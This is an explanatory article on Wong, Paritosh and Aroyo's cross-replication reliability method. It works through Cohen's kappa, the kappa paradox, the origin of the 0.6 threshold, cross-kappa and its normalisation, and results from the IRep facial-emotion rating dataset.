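# Cross-replication reliability: Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo's method for interpreting agreement between human raters

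## Agreement between raters and the case against a fixed threshold

Cross-replication reliability (xRR) is a method for interpreting agreement between human raters. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo of Google Research proposed it in *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) to replace the habit of comparing an agreement score with a fixed threshold, usually 0.6. A second group of people rates the same items, and the researcher compares the agreement within each group with the agreement between the groups.

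### Why ratings need a check

Much of the data used to train and test machine learning models comes from human judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic or which emotion a face in a video shows. Often there is no answer key to check these judgements against. If two people give unrelated answers about the same comment, the label depends mostly on who rated it and carries little information about the comment.

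*Human Computation Must Be Reproducible*, a 2012 paper by Paritosh, argued for treating human ratings like the readings of a scientific instrument. "Human computation" means giving people the steps of a computation that are hard to automate. The paper asked those who use it to ensure, measure and report reproducibility, which is the degree to which different people, working under varying conditions and in different places, arrive at the same answers. Answers indistinguishable from chance carry almost no information, and a computer can generate random answers far more cheaply. Reproducibility does not guarantee truth, since two observers with the same prejudice may agree and both be wrong. Agreement also means little if the raters talked to each other first, because prestigious members of a group can sway the rest, and the resulting agreement reflects the group more than the guidelines.

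### Cohen's kappa

The obvious measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. The trouble is that people who pay no attention at all can agree quite often. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a blog post by data scientists at Google, gives the example of two people who ignore the images in front of them and each roll a die, answering yes on a six. They agree 72% of the time. If each rolls two dice and answers yes only on a double six, they agree about 95% of the time. (The post puts this at 85%, which would be right for an event that comes up once in 12 throws; a double six comes up once in 36.)

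In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now the standard one:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters answered independently, each with their own overall rates of yes and no. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict.

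Two raters can agree equally often on two sets of items and get very different kappas. Say they label 1,000 items yes or no. Both say yes to 10 items, both say no to 970, and each says yes to 10 that the other labels no, so they agree on 98% of the items. Each says yes 2% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. If they instead both say yes to 490 items and both say no to 490, with the same 20 disagreements, they still agree on 98%. But each now says yes half the time, so chance agreement drops to 0.5 and kappa is (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96.

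Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, though how paradoxical it is can be disputed. In the first dataset, at least one rater said yes to 30 items, but both said yes to only 10 of them. That is a concern for anyone collecting the data to find the rare yeses, and a kappa of 0.49 reflects it better than 98% agreement does. Paritosh takes this side, holding that the test on skewed data is whether raters can agree on the rare category.

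Kappa stops being informative, though, when one rater gives the same answer to every item. Then $p_o$ equals $p_e$ and kappa is zero, however often the other rater agrees. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although its two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. The second 0.00 can only be a convention, because the formula gives zero divided by zero when both raters give every item the same score. With almost no dissenting scores among 14 items, no coefficient can show whether the raters are able to tell the categories apart.

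### Where the 0.6 comes from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, gave names to ranges of kappa:

| Name for the agreement | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 to 1 |
| Substantial | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| Slight | 0 to 0.20 |
| Poor | below 0 |

Landis and Koch divided kappa values into named ranges so that they could describe agreement consistently in one example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", offered them as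 benchmarks for this example, and did not set a minimum that data must reach.

The 0.6 rule therefore comes from later users, who turned the line between "moderate" and "substantial" into a pass mark. Wong and colleagues cite the 1977 paper for the threshold and call the practice the "Landis-Koch approach", a name that is unfair to Landis and Koch. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of 591 papers that introduced language datasets, also misreads the 1977 paper. It faults researchers for applying the bands to tasks with more than two categories, on the ground that Landis and Koch had only binary labels in mind, but their example had four categories.

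The survey is more convincing when it says that the bands have no theoretical foundation, and it lists several alternatives. One calls scores of 0.75 and above "excellent" and scores from 0.40 up to 0.75 fair to good. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a closely related coefficient called alpha, regards data below 0.667 as unreliable. A score of 0.62 is therefore substantial under the original bands, fair to good under the first alternative, and unreliable by Krippendorff's standard.

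Cut-offs have some support from practice. Artstein and Poesio reviewed their field's agreement coefficients in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. According to the 2023 survey, they found that such cut-offs worked well in their experience and that datasets with lower scores tended to be unreliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still repeats the convention that kappas above 0.6 are "generally considered acceptable". James (2026) is more guarded in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, writing that the thresholds are not universally accepted and citing Wong and colleagues for the view that they are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks.

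### What changed in data collection

Wong and colleagues begin their case against a fixed threshold with a change in who the raters are. Raters used to be two graduate students following detailed guidelines, but now they are mostly crowd workers, who differ widely in culture and training. A fixed threshold treats disagreement between these workers as error, even though it may reflect real differences in how people read a comment.

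The tasks also differ, and many ask for judgements on which reasonable people disagree. Wong and colleagues report that inter-rater reliability (IRR), the chance-corrected agreement within one round of rating, is between 0.2 and 0.4 for the toxicity of online discussions. For user satisfaction or preference in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, it is typically between 0.3 and 0.5. In one study of emotions in faces, more than 80% of the IRR values were below 0.6. A strict 0.6 threshold would reject nearly all of these data. Some of the low values might have been avoidable, since careless guidelines can also produce an IRR of 0.3, but a researcher cannot tell from the value alone whether it reflects poor guidelines or real differences in judgement.

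Imbalanced data is another problem for a fixed threshold. Researchers once balanced their datasets on purpose, but many of the most important judgements now concern rare events such as disease or financial fraud. In the worked example above, imbalance lowered kappa from 0.96 to 0.49, below the 0.6 threshold, even though the number of disagreements stayed at 20.

Wong and colleagues believe the rigid scale has led machine-learning and crowdsourcing researchers to stop reporting IRR. They say that three of the most cited datasets were published without it: SQuAD (questions about passages of text), ImageNet (labelled images) and Freebase (a database of facts). Paritosh co-authored the Freebase paper, so the criticism applies to his own work too.

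Patchy reporting of agreement is a problem, but "abandoned" is too strong a word for it. In the 2023 survey, 52% of the papers that used human annotators reported at least one agreement measure, though the sample came from leading venues and probably makes the field look better than it is. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined machine-learning papers in social computing and found that 70% of the 37 papers in which several people had rated the same items reported agreement. Just under half of all the papers with original human annotation did not make clear whether more than one person had rated the same items.

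The survey also casts doubt on the idea that a harsh cut-off was to blame. Only 16% of the papers cited a published range to interpret their score, while 52% gave the number with no comment. Most of the reported alphas were below 0.667, and the papers were still published at good conferences, so the threshold was not keeping much data out, at least in language research. The more common problem was that papers did not explain what the number meant, and a better way of interpreting it would help with that whatever the cause.

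### Why raw agreement and accuracy will not do

Wong and colleagues note that researchers use percentage agreement, accuracy against the raters' consensus, and accuracy against "ground truth" in place of IRR. They reject all three. None corrects for chance, so all are inflated when one class dominates. For example, if the consensus is yes on 20 items out of 1,000, a rater who says no to everything is 98% accurate.

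Paritosh's 2012 paper has a version with higher stakes. One airport bag in a thousand is unsafe, and two agents each label bags "unsafe" at random at that same rate. Both say "safe" for 99.8% of bags, and both are right to say so for 99.7%, but there is almost no chance that both will catch an unsafe bag.

Accuracy also assumes that each item has a correct answer, which is doubtful for toxicity or facial expressions. And when the reference labels are unreliable, even the best rater can't reach 100% accuracy against them.

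### Other answers to the paradox

As one remedy, a University at Buffalo teaching page, *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, suggests choosing the cases for a reliability study so that positives and negatives are roughly balanced. This works when the researcher controls the sample and can find enough positives.

Others keep the data as they are and change how they interpret kappa. Wong and colleagues cite Bruckner and Yoder, who showed in 2006 that imbalance puts a practical limit on kappa and suggested interpreting it in relation to the base rate. On that view, a kappa of 0.49 is a better result when 2% of the answers are yes than when 50% are.

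A more popular course is to swap the coefficient. Gwet (2002) objected that kappa is highly sensitive both to how common a trait is and to differences in how often the two raters report it, which makes it unstable and hard to interpret. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, keeps the form of the kappa formula but sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of yes answers, so that chance agreement shrinks as yes becomes rare. Another option is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which for two categories is simply $2p_o - 1$. On the two datasets worked through earlier they give:

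| Share of yes answers | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Both coefficients remove the paradox, but each has a drawback. PABAK only rescales raw agreement, so it gives the two datasets the same score. AC1 gives the dataset with rare yeses a slightly higher score, even though its raters agreed on only a third of the items that at least one of them had marked yes.

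A new coefficient also leaves open what counts as a good score. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give in India, uses PABAK instead of kappa because its validators approved nearly every translation they checked. It then labels the PABAK values "almost perfect" using the Landis and Koch scale. On that scale, the same switch from kappa to PABAK moves the 2% dataset from "moderate" to "almost perfect", though no rating has changed. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of harms from AI, is more careful and reports observed agreement, kappa and AC1 together, so readers can at least see the effect of the imbalance.

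Pontius and Millones go furthest: as Wong and colleagues report, they suggest giving up kappa altogether.

### Keeping IRR and changing the comparison

Wong and colleagues still consider inter-rater reliability (IRR) the "best bet for ensuring data reliability", but they object to interpreting it on an absolute scale. A single IRR value combines the effects of class imbalance, item difficulty, the clarity of the guidelines, the skill of the raters and the ambiguity of the task. Nobody can separate these effects using one number, so a 0.3 on toxicity and a 0.7 on another task are not comparable.

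A replication, in which people rate the same items again with one condition changed, keeps most of the other influences on agreement constant. If only the rater pool differs, a gap between the two inter-rater reliability (IRR) scores suggests that the raters are the cause. A replication also allows raters in different rounds to be compared, and Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo devised a coefficient called cross-kappa to measure their agreement. It can show that two pools each agree internally but not with each other. Cross-kappa is closer than ordinary IRR to what Paritosh meant by reproducibility in 2012. That definition already included different people, conditions and places, but the recommended measure was ordinary IRR.

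Comparing replications on the same items only partly avoids the problem of class imbalance, though Wong and colleagues say it sidesteps it. Kappa depends on how often raters say yes, and two pools of raters can say yes to the same 1,000 items at very different rates, which gives them different levels of chance agreement. Wong and colleagues list the behaviour of their measures under high imbalance as a matter for further analysis.

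## How cross-kappa and its normalised form are calculated

Cross-kappa, written κx, extends Cohen's kappa from two raters to two pools of raters. It averages disagreement over every pair made up of one rater from each pool, and compares that average with the disagreement expected by chance.

### Why Cohen's kappa and not Krippendorff's alpha

Wong and colleagues based cross-kappa on Cohen's kappa because it lets the two sides have different overall rates of each answer. Krippendorff's alpha may seem a more obvious starting point because it handles any number of raters and answers. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) chose it for this reason to measure agreement within a group in *GRASP*, a framework for comparing demographic groups of raters.

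Suppose experts flag 10% of comments as toxic and crowd workers flag 30%. Kappa uses the two rates separately, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66. Alpha pools the ratings into a single rate, which is 20% if both groups give the same number of ratings, so chance agreement is about 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. The difference is small, but pooling assumes that both groups come from one population, and a replication with a new pool of raters tests that assumption.

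### The formula

Let pool X give $R$ ratings to each of $n$ items, and let pool Y give $S$ ratings to each of the same items. Write $x_{ri}$ for the $r$-th rating of item $i$ in pool X, $y_{si}$ for the $s$-th rating in pool Y, and $D$ for the distance between two ratings. Then

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

$$d_o = \frac{1}{nRS}\sum_{i}\sum_{r}\sum_{s} D(x_{ri}, y_{si}) \qquad d_e = \frac{1}{n^2RS}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{r}\sum_{s} D(x_{ri}, y_{sj})$$

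The observed disagreement, $d_o$, is the average distance between a rating from X and a rating from Y of the same item. The expected disagreement, $d_e$, is the average distance over all pairs of one rating from X and one from Y, whether or not they are of the same item. If the two averages are equal, the pools agree no better on the same item than on two items picked at random, and κx is 0.

For categories, $D$ is 0 if the two answers match and 1 if they differ, and with one rater in each pool the formula reduces to Cohen's kappa. For numbers, $D$ is the squared difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. When some ratings are missing, Bechger, Hemker and Maris (2001), in *About the Cluster Kappa Coefficient*, count only the pairs in which both raters rated the item, so items with more ratings carry more weight. They add that ratings must go missing randomly.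 If crowd workers skip the hardest items, the pools will seem to agree more than they do.

Schouten had already proposed a kappa for two groups of raters in 1982. It averages observed agreement and chance agreement over all cross-group pairs, then puts the two averages into Cohen's formula. When the ratings are categorical and none are missing, this is exactly κx. Bechger and colleagues studied Schouten's coefficient, and Vanbelle and Albert (2009) proposed an alternative in *Agreement Between Two Independent Groups of Raters*. Wong and colleagues cite neither Schouten nor Vanbelle and Albert. Their contribution is better described as a new use for the coefficient and a way to correct it for low agreement within each pool.

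### A worked example

Two raters in each pool give four items a 1 (yes) or a 0 (no).

| Item | Pool X | Pool Y | Cross-pool pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 of 4 |

Four of the 16 same-item pairs disagree, so $d_o$ = 0.25. For $d_e$ there are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs. Each pool gave three 1s and five 0s, so 3 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 30 of the 64 pairs disagree, and $d_e$ = 30/64, or about 0.469. Cross-kappa is 1 − 0.25/0.469 = 0.467.

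The next step uses the IRR of each pool. The raters in X agree on three of four items. One says yes half the time and the other a quarter of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The same calculation for Y also gives 0.5.

Normalised cross-kappa divides κx by the geometric mean of the two IRRs:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{IRR_X \times IRR_Y}} = \frac{0.467}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}} = 0.93$$

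With so few ratings, the result depends on which coefficient is used for the IRR. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.533 for each pool, which lowers the normalised value to 0.88. Fleiss's kappa, which merges the ratings within a pool before calculating chance agreement, is 0.467 and raises the normalised value to exactly 1. The three values converge as the number of ratings grows, unless some raters in a pool persistently say yes more often than others. A paper that reports a normalised value should therefore state which IRR coefficient was used.

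### Correcting for disagreement within each pool

The division comes from a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman devised for correlations. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of gene activity in yeast, sets out the reasoning briefly, and it carries over to ratings. Treat each rating as the sum of a true value and some noise. Here "true value" means only the average answer that the whole pool would give to the item, with no assumption that the answer is correct. If the noise in X has nothing to do with the noise in Y, it cancels out of their covariance, as *Accounting for Experimental Noise* explains. It still adds to the variance of each. The observed correlation is therefore too low:

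$$\text{corr}(X, Y) = \text{corr}(T_X, T_Y) \times \sqrt{rel_X \times rel_Y}$$

$T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the true values, and the reliability $rel_X$ is the share of the variance in X that comes from $T_X$. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the correlation between the true values. Wong and colleagues replace the observed correlation with κx and the reliabilities with the two IRRs.

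Kappa is not a correlation, so the substitution needs a justification. For yes-or-no ratings, Vanbelle and Albert's model provides one. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the overall rates of yes in the two pools. Within a pool, the share of raters who would say yes varies from item to item. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of those shares, and $\rho$ their correlation across items. Each pool's IRR is $\sigma^2 / \pi(1-\pi)$, and their equations give

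$$\kappa_x = \frac{2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\pi_1(1-\pi_2) + \pi_2(1-\pi_1)}$$

If both pools say yes equally often, the right-hand side simplifies to $\rho\sqrt{IRR_X \times IRR_Y}$, so normalised cross-kappa equals $\rho$, the correlation between the two pools' shares of yes.

Low IRR thus lowers κx even when the pools see the items the same way. If both IRRs are 0.3 and the two pools answer yes at the same rate, κx cannot exceed 0.3. In a perfect replication, where the new raters come from a population that rates as the old one does, κx equals both IRRs and the normalised value is 1.

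Vanbelle and Albert's data come close to this case. They asked 39 medical students and 11 experts to rate, on a five-point scale, how a new piece of information changed the likelihood of a clinical assumption in each of 34 situations. The IRR was 0.22 among the experts and 0.29 among the students. If the five answers are treated as separate categories, κx calculated from their table is 0.25 and the normalised value is 0.98. Both IRRs and κx are far below 0.6, but a student and an expert agreed about as well as two experts did, which a fixed threshold cannot show.

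Two pools can differ even when the normalised value is 1. For example, IRRs of 0.36 and 0.64 with a κx of 0.48 also give a value of 1. In this case, the two pools tend towards the same answer on each item, but raters in one pool disagree with each other much more.

Vanbelle and Albert wanted a coefficient that reaches 1 only if the share of each answer is the same in both groups on every item. They objected that Schouten's coefficient also requires each group to be unanimous. They therefore replaced the 1 in the denominator of kappa with the highest agreement that the two groups could reach, given how divided each is. On the medical data, with squared differences, this raises the coefficient from 0.35 to 0.72. But in the worked example above, their coefficient stays at 0.47, half the normalised cross-kappa, because at least one pool was unanimous on every item and their estimate uses the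 agreement within the less divided pool as the maximum.

Unofficial Google Data Science describes normalised cross-kappa as showing how the aggregated ratings of one pool correlate with those of the other. This holds for averages over a very large number of raters, but few datasets have that many. The same post derives the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings as $k \times IRR / (1 + (k-1) \times IRR)$. With three ratings per item and an IRR of 0.3, the reliability is 0.56. If both pools are like this and the normalised value is 0.9, their three-rating averages will correlate at about 0.51.

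### Pools that say yes at different rates

The result above assumes that both pools say yes at the same rate. When the rates differ, the denominator grows and the normalised value falls below $\rho$, no matter how well the pools agree about which items deserve a yes more than others. If one pool says yes 10% of the time and the other 50%, the normalised value can't exceed 0.6, even when $\rho$ is 1.

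The effect is much stronger when one answer is rare. If the two pools give an answer at rates of 50% and 54%, the ceiling is above 0.99, but at rates of 1% and 5%, the same four-point gap lowers it to 0.74. Wong and colleagues had not tested the measure under heavy imbalance, where these figures suggest that small differences in strictness would strongly affect it. Differences in strictness also lower the ceiling for numerical ratings. If one pool scores every item a point higher than the other, and the ratings in each pool have a standard deviation of one point, the ceiling is 0.67.

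In a real case from Bechger and colleagues, eight referees judged 181 conference abstracts, and two were stricter than the rest. Those two recommended a talk for about 37% of the abstracts, and the other six for about 55%. Agreement was 0.249 among the six, 0.213 between the strict two and 0.169 across the groups, which gives a normalised value of 0.73. The difference in strictness alone would have limited this value to about 0.94, so most of the shortfall from 1 came from disagreement over which abstracts were better.

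Whether an agreement measure should penalise differences in strictness depends on its purpose. A company replacing one pool with another needs to know if the new raters flag five times as many posts, and a measure that ignored this would be misleading. The penalty is unhelpful to a researcher who only needs the items in the right order. Publishing each pool's rate of each answer beside κx lets readers separate differences in strictness from other disagreement.

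### Can cross-kappa fall below zero?

Cross-kappa (κx) can be negative, although Wong and colleagues state that it lies between 0 and 1 in theory. Suppose pool X rates two items (1, 1) and (0, 0), and pool Y rates them (0, 0) and (1, 1). Every cross-pool pair of ratings on the same item disagrees, so $d_o$ = 1. Half of all cross-pool pairs disagree, so $d_e$ = 0.5. Cross-kappa is therefore 1 − 1/0.5 = −1. Each pool agrees perfectly within itself, so the normalised value is also −1.

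The range is therefore −1 to 1. Bechger and colleagues state the same range for Schouten's coefficient and note that −1 is possible only when chance agreement is one half. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) also gives this range for kappa coefficients. The narrower range is right only if the pools never tend toward opposite ratings, which is a reasonable expectation for most tasks but not a property of the formula. A strongly negative value might mean that one pool read the scale backwards, or that two communities hold opposite views of the items. A slightly negative value can easily be sampling error around zero.

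### Putting a margin of error on the result

Wong and colleagues offered no confidence intervals. Unofficial Google Data Science recommends the bootstrap. This method draws items at random from the dataset, with replacement, to form a sample of the same size, recomputes κx, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much κx might vary with a different sample of items. Bechger and colleagues had already used the bootstrap for Schouten's coefficient and suggest 50 to 200 rounds to estimate the coefficient's variance. Vanbelle and Albert prefer the jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time.

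In these papers, both procedures resample the items and keep the raters fixed, which suits a claim about these particular raters. A claim about the population they came from needs a wider margin of error when each pool has few raters, and a researcher could get one by resampling the raters as well.

Prabhakaran and colleagues instead test significance by shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters, leaving each rater's answers intact, and recomputing the cross-group agreement. They do this because ordinary significance tests assume independent observations, and ratings by the same person or of the same item are not independent. If only a small percentage of the shuffled values are as extreme as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it. Because testing many groups will produce some false positives, they report results both with and without a correction for the number of tests.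 The method can show that group membership matters to agreement, but it doesn't give a confidence interval for κx.

Uncertainty matters even more for the normalised value, because its denominator is also estimated. The agreement between the two strict referees had a 90% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.35. Raising it from the bottom of that interval to the top, with everything else fixed, lowers the normalised cross-kappa from 1.20 to 0.57.

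Psychologists have had the same problem with Spearman's original correction. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, simulated pairs of noisy laboratory tasks whose true correlation was 0.80. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10.1% of them exceeded 1. Noise of this kind is enough to explain normalised cross-kappas above 1, which also occur in Wong and colleagues' own data. The correction is least stable when reliability is low, but the method is most appealing for tasks with low IRR. Rating more items or collecting more ratings per item helps.

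### The cost of the calculation

Calculating the expected disagreement requires comparing every rating in one pool with every rating in the other, for a total of $n^2RS$ pairs. With 10,000 items and three ratings per item from each pool, that is 900 million comparisons. Wong and colleagues list this amount of computation among the method's limits.

Google Research's *xRR (Cross-replication Reliability)*, a Java library released to accompany the paper, accepts either raw ratings or counts already totalled for each item, such as three raters who chose "sad" and one who chose "awe". The number of ratings can vary between items and between pools. Counting in advance reduces the work within each item, but the amount of computation still grows with the square of the number of items. Collecting each pool's answers into a single histogram would avoid this, and the documentation lists it as a future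 improvement. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to the code to September 2021.

For categories and squared differences, anyone who writes their own code can calculate $d_e$ in one pass through the data, without comparing every rating in X with every rating in Y. For categories, $d_e$ depends only on how often each pool gave each answer, so the worked example needed two multiplications instead of 64 comparisons. For squared differences, $d_e$ is the variance of the ratings in X, plus the variance in Y, plus the square of the difference between their means.

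### A version based on a statistical model

In 2023 Unofficial Google Data Science also published a way to estimate cross-replication reliability from a model of how people rate, and applied it to ratings of advertisements. In this approach the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) takes the place of IRR, and xCC takes the place of κx. For numerical ratings, the model treats each one as a sum of four parts:

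$$\text{rating} = \mu_s + \eta_{is} + \lambda_{ls} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the average level of pool $s$, $\eta_{is}$ is how far item $i$ stands above or below that level in the eyes of the pool, $\lambda_{ls}$ is the personal bias of rater $l$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Each item has two values of $\eta$, one per pool, and the model estimates the correlation $\rho$ between them. The ICC of a pool is the variance of its item values divided by the total variance from items, raters and noise. Then

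$$\text{xCC} = \rho \times \sqrt{ICC_0} \times \sqrt{ICC_1}$$

This is Spearman's relation again, with $\rho$ as the normalised xCC. Because $\rho$ is a correlation inside the model, it cannot exceed 1. Each pool has its own average level, so a uniformly stricter pool lowers normalised κx but not $\rho$. The two normalised measures can therefore differ on the same data, and a researcher interested in strictness has to look at the $\mu_s$ values. Fitting the model also yields margins of error directly.

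The model assumes that item values, rater biases and noise all follow normal distributions. It also assumes that a rater's bias is the same on every item, so it can represent someone who finds all jokes funnier than others do, but not someone who is harsh about political jokes and lenient about puns. The noise is assumed to have the same variance in both pools, which is doubtful when one consists of trained experts and the other of crowd workers. According to the post, a model with wrong assumptions can lead to wrong conclusions, and fitting a model often takes far more computation than using the direct formulas.

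For yes-or-no ratings, the model converts the sum of average level, item value and rater bias into a probability of yes, so the ICC describes an underlying, unobserved scale. The noise variance on that scale is fixed at $\pi^2/3$ (about 3.29), whatever the balance of yes and no. According to the post, the resulting ICCs are somewhat higher than those from other methods but cannot reach 1 even when all raters agree perfectly. An ICC of 0.5 from this model is therefore not interchangeable with a kappa of 0.5.

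A model also cannot make up for data that are too noisy. Rouder and colleagues applied hierarchical models, the family that includes xCC, to their psychological tasks. The models' estimates were closer to the true correlations than those from Spearman's correction, but still too imprecise to establish whether the tasks measured the same ability. Rouder and colleagues thought the models were useful mainly because they showed the uncertainty and so made researchers less likely to mistake noise for a finding.

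## What replicated datasets showed

Wong and colleagues applied cross-kappa (κx) to the International Replication (IRep) dataset, which they released with their paper. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest watched short videos of faces and ticked every emotion they saw from a list of 30, or "unsure" if they could not tell. Each video had at most two raters per city.

Each rater who watched a video in IRep gave 31 yes-or-no answers about it. The dataset has 127,078 of these sets of answers, covering 38,499 videos, so the average video has a little over three ratings. Wong and colleagues describe IRep as four million judgements, which counts every answer separately (127,078 × 31 = 3,939,418) and makes the dataset sound larger than it is.

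### Four labels

Each label counts as a separate yes-or-no task with its own IRR in each city and its own κx for each pair of cities. The results for four of them show why the numbers have to be read together:

| Label | Cities | IRRs | κx | Normalised κx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
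| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contemplation | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.05, 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

For sadness, raters in Mexico City agree with raters in Budapest almost as much as they agree with each other. Contentment has similar IRRs, but raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agree only within their own city about which faces look content. There is no agreement between the two groups. This doesn't show up in the IRRs, because each one measures agreement within a single city.

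Raters within each city barely agree about awe, and κx between the two cities is only 0.08. Normalisation adjusts for the low agreement within each city and raises the value to 0.69, so the low κx is weak evidence that the two cities see awe differently. Contemplation has the widest spread of IRRs, from 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.12 in Budapest to 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur.

The 0.6 threshold would have worked poorly here. Only 12 of the 93 IRRs exceed it, all from Kuala Lumpur. They include the IRRs for contentment and contemplation, two labels on which Kuala Lumpur's raters barely agreed with raters elsewhere. The threshold would have kept both labels and rejected sadness in Mexico City and Budapest.

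Kuala Lumpur has the highest IRR on all 31 labels. However, its median normalised κx with Mexico City (0.74) and with Budapest (0.48) is lower than the 0.86 between those two cities. Wong and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that a crowd IRR far above that of trusted raters may point to collusion or oversimplified guidelines. Either might explain Kuala Lumpur's results, as might a real similarity in how its raters read faces. The released data do not identify individual raters, so nobody outside the project can check whether a few prolific raters account for the pattern.

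### Normalised values above 1

Seven of the 93 normalised values are above 1, the value that is supposed to mean a perfect replication. Shame has a value of 2.31 for Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur and 2.15 for Mexico City and Budapest, and pride has a value of 1.41 for Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur. The other four values, for amusement, disgust, pain and desire in Mexico City and Budapest, are between 1.00 and 1.09.

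Pain and desire have IRRs above 0.4 in both cities, and their normalized values exceed 1 by less than 0.02, which looks like ordinary sampling error around a true value close to 1. Shame's IRR in Mexico City is only 0.019, and dividing by the square root of such a small number inflates the result. If that IRR had been 0.10, shame's normalized value would have been 1.01 instead of 2.31. Wong and colleagues mention in a footnote that Spearman's correction can exceed 1, but they do not discuss the seven cases in their own data where it does.

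Some values below 1 are just as sensitive to small changes in IRR. Contemplation has a normalised κx of 0.90 for Mexico City and Budapest, which looks like an excellent replication. The value would be 1.18 if Mexico City's IRR were 0.03 instead of 0.05, and 0.72 if it were 0.08.

Wong and colleagues also compared normalised κx with Spearman's corrected correlation across all 93 cases and found a correlation of 0.99. They take this as grounds for interpreting normalised κx as a correlation between the cities' average ratings. This is weaker support than it sounds, because both measures use the same ratings and correct for low reliability, and for yes-or-no answers kappa equals the ordinary correlation whenever the two sides say yes equally often. The correlation could also be 0.99 if one measure were always a fifth lower than the other. The result suggests, however, that differences in how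 freely raters in each city ticked each label rarely changed which labels came out as similar.

### Did only the raters differ?

Wong and colleagues write that the variation in contemplation's IRR is "strictly attributed to rater pool differences", because the samples, platforms and templates were the same. Their own appendix shows that the samples were not the same:

| City | Videos rated | Rows of ratings | Average hourly pay |
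|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | 22,955 | 45,751 | $12 |
| Kuala Lumpur | 13,422 | 26,811 | $14 |
| Budapest | 27,666 | 54,516 | $20 |

With these totals, the three pools can have at most 12,772 of the 38,499 videos in common, or one in three. The paper does not report how many videos each pair of cities shared. If Kuala Lumpur's raters happened to get clearer expressions, that alone would raise their IRRs. The mismatch in videos could also help push normalised values above 1, since κx can use only the videos that two cities share, while each IRR can use every video a city rated.

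*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) allows a fairer comparison because it compares the pools on the same set of about 1,090 IRep videos. Its text lists the cities as Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest, but its figures match those of 2021 only if the order is Budapest, Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur. If so, contemplation has an IRR of 0.13 in Budapest, 0.09 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur. The gap remains, and the raters are the most likely explanation for it.

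Other IRRs changed a lot with the choice of videos. In Budapest, the IRR for disgust rises from 0.25 on the whole dataset to 0.52 on the smaller set, while the IRR for pain falls from 0.44 to 0.15. The two papers used different coefficients, but that would make little difference for ratings like these. Some of the change must be due to chance, since 1,090 videos contain few examples of a rare emotion. Even so, a difference in IRR between pools that rated different videos is weak evidence that the raters themselves differ.

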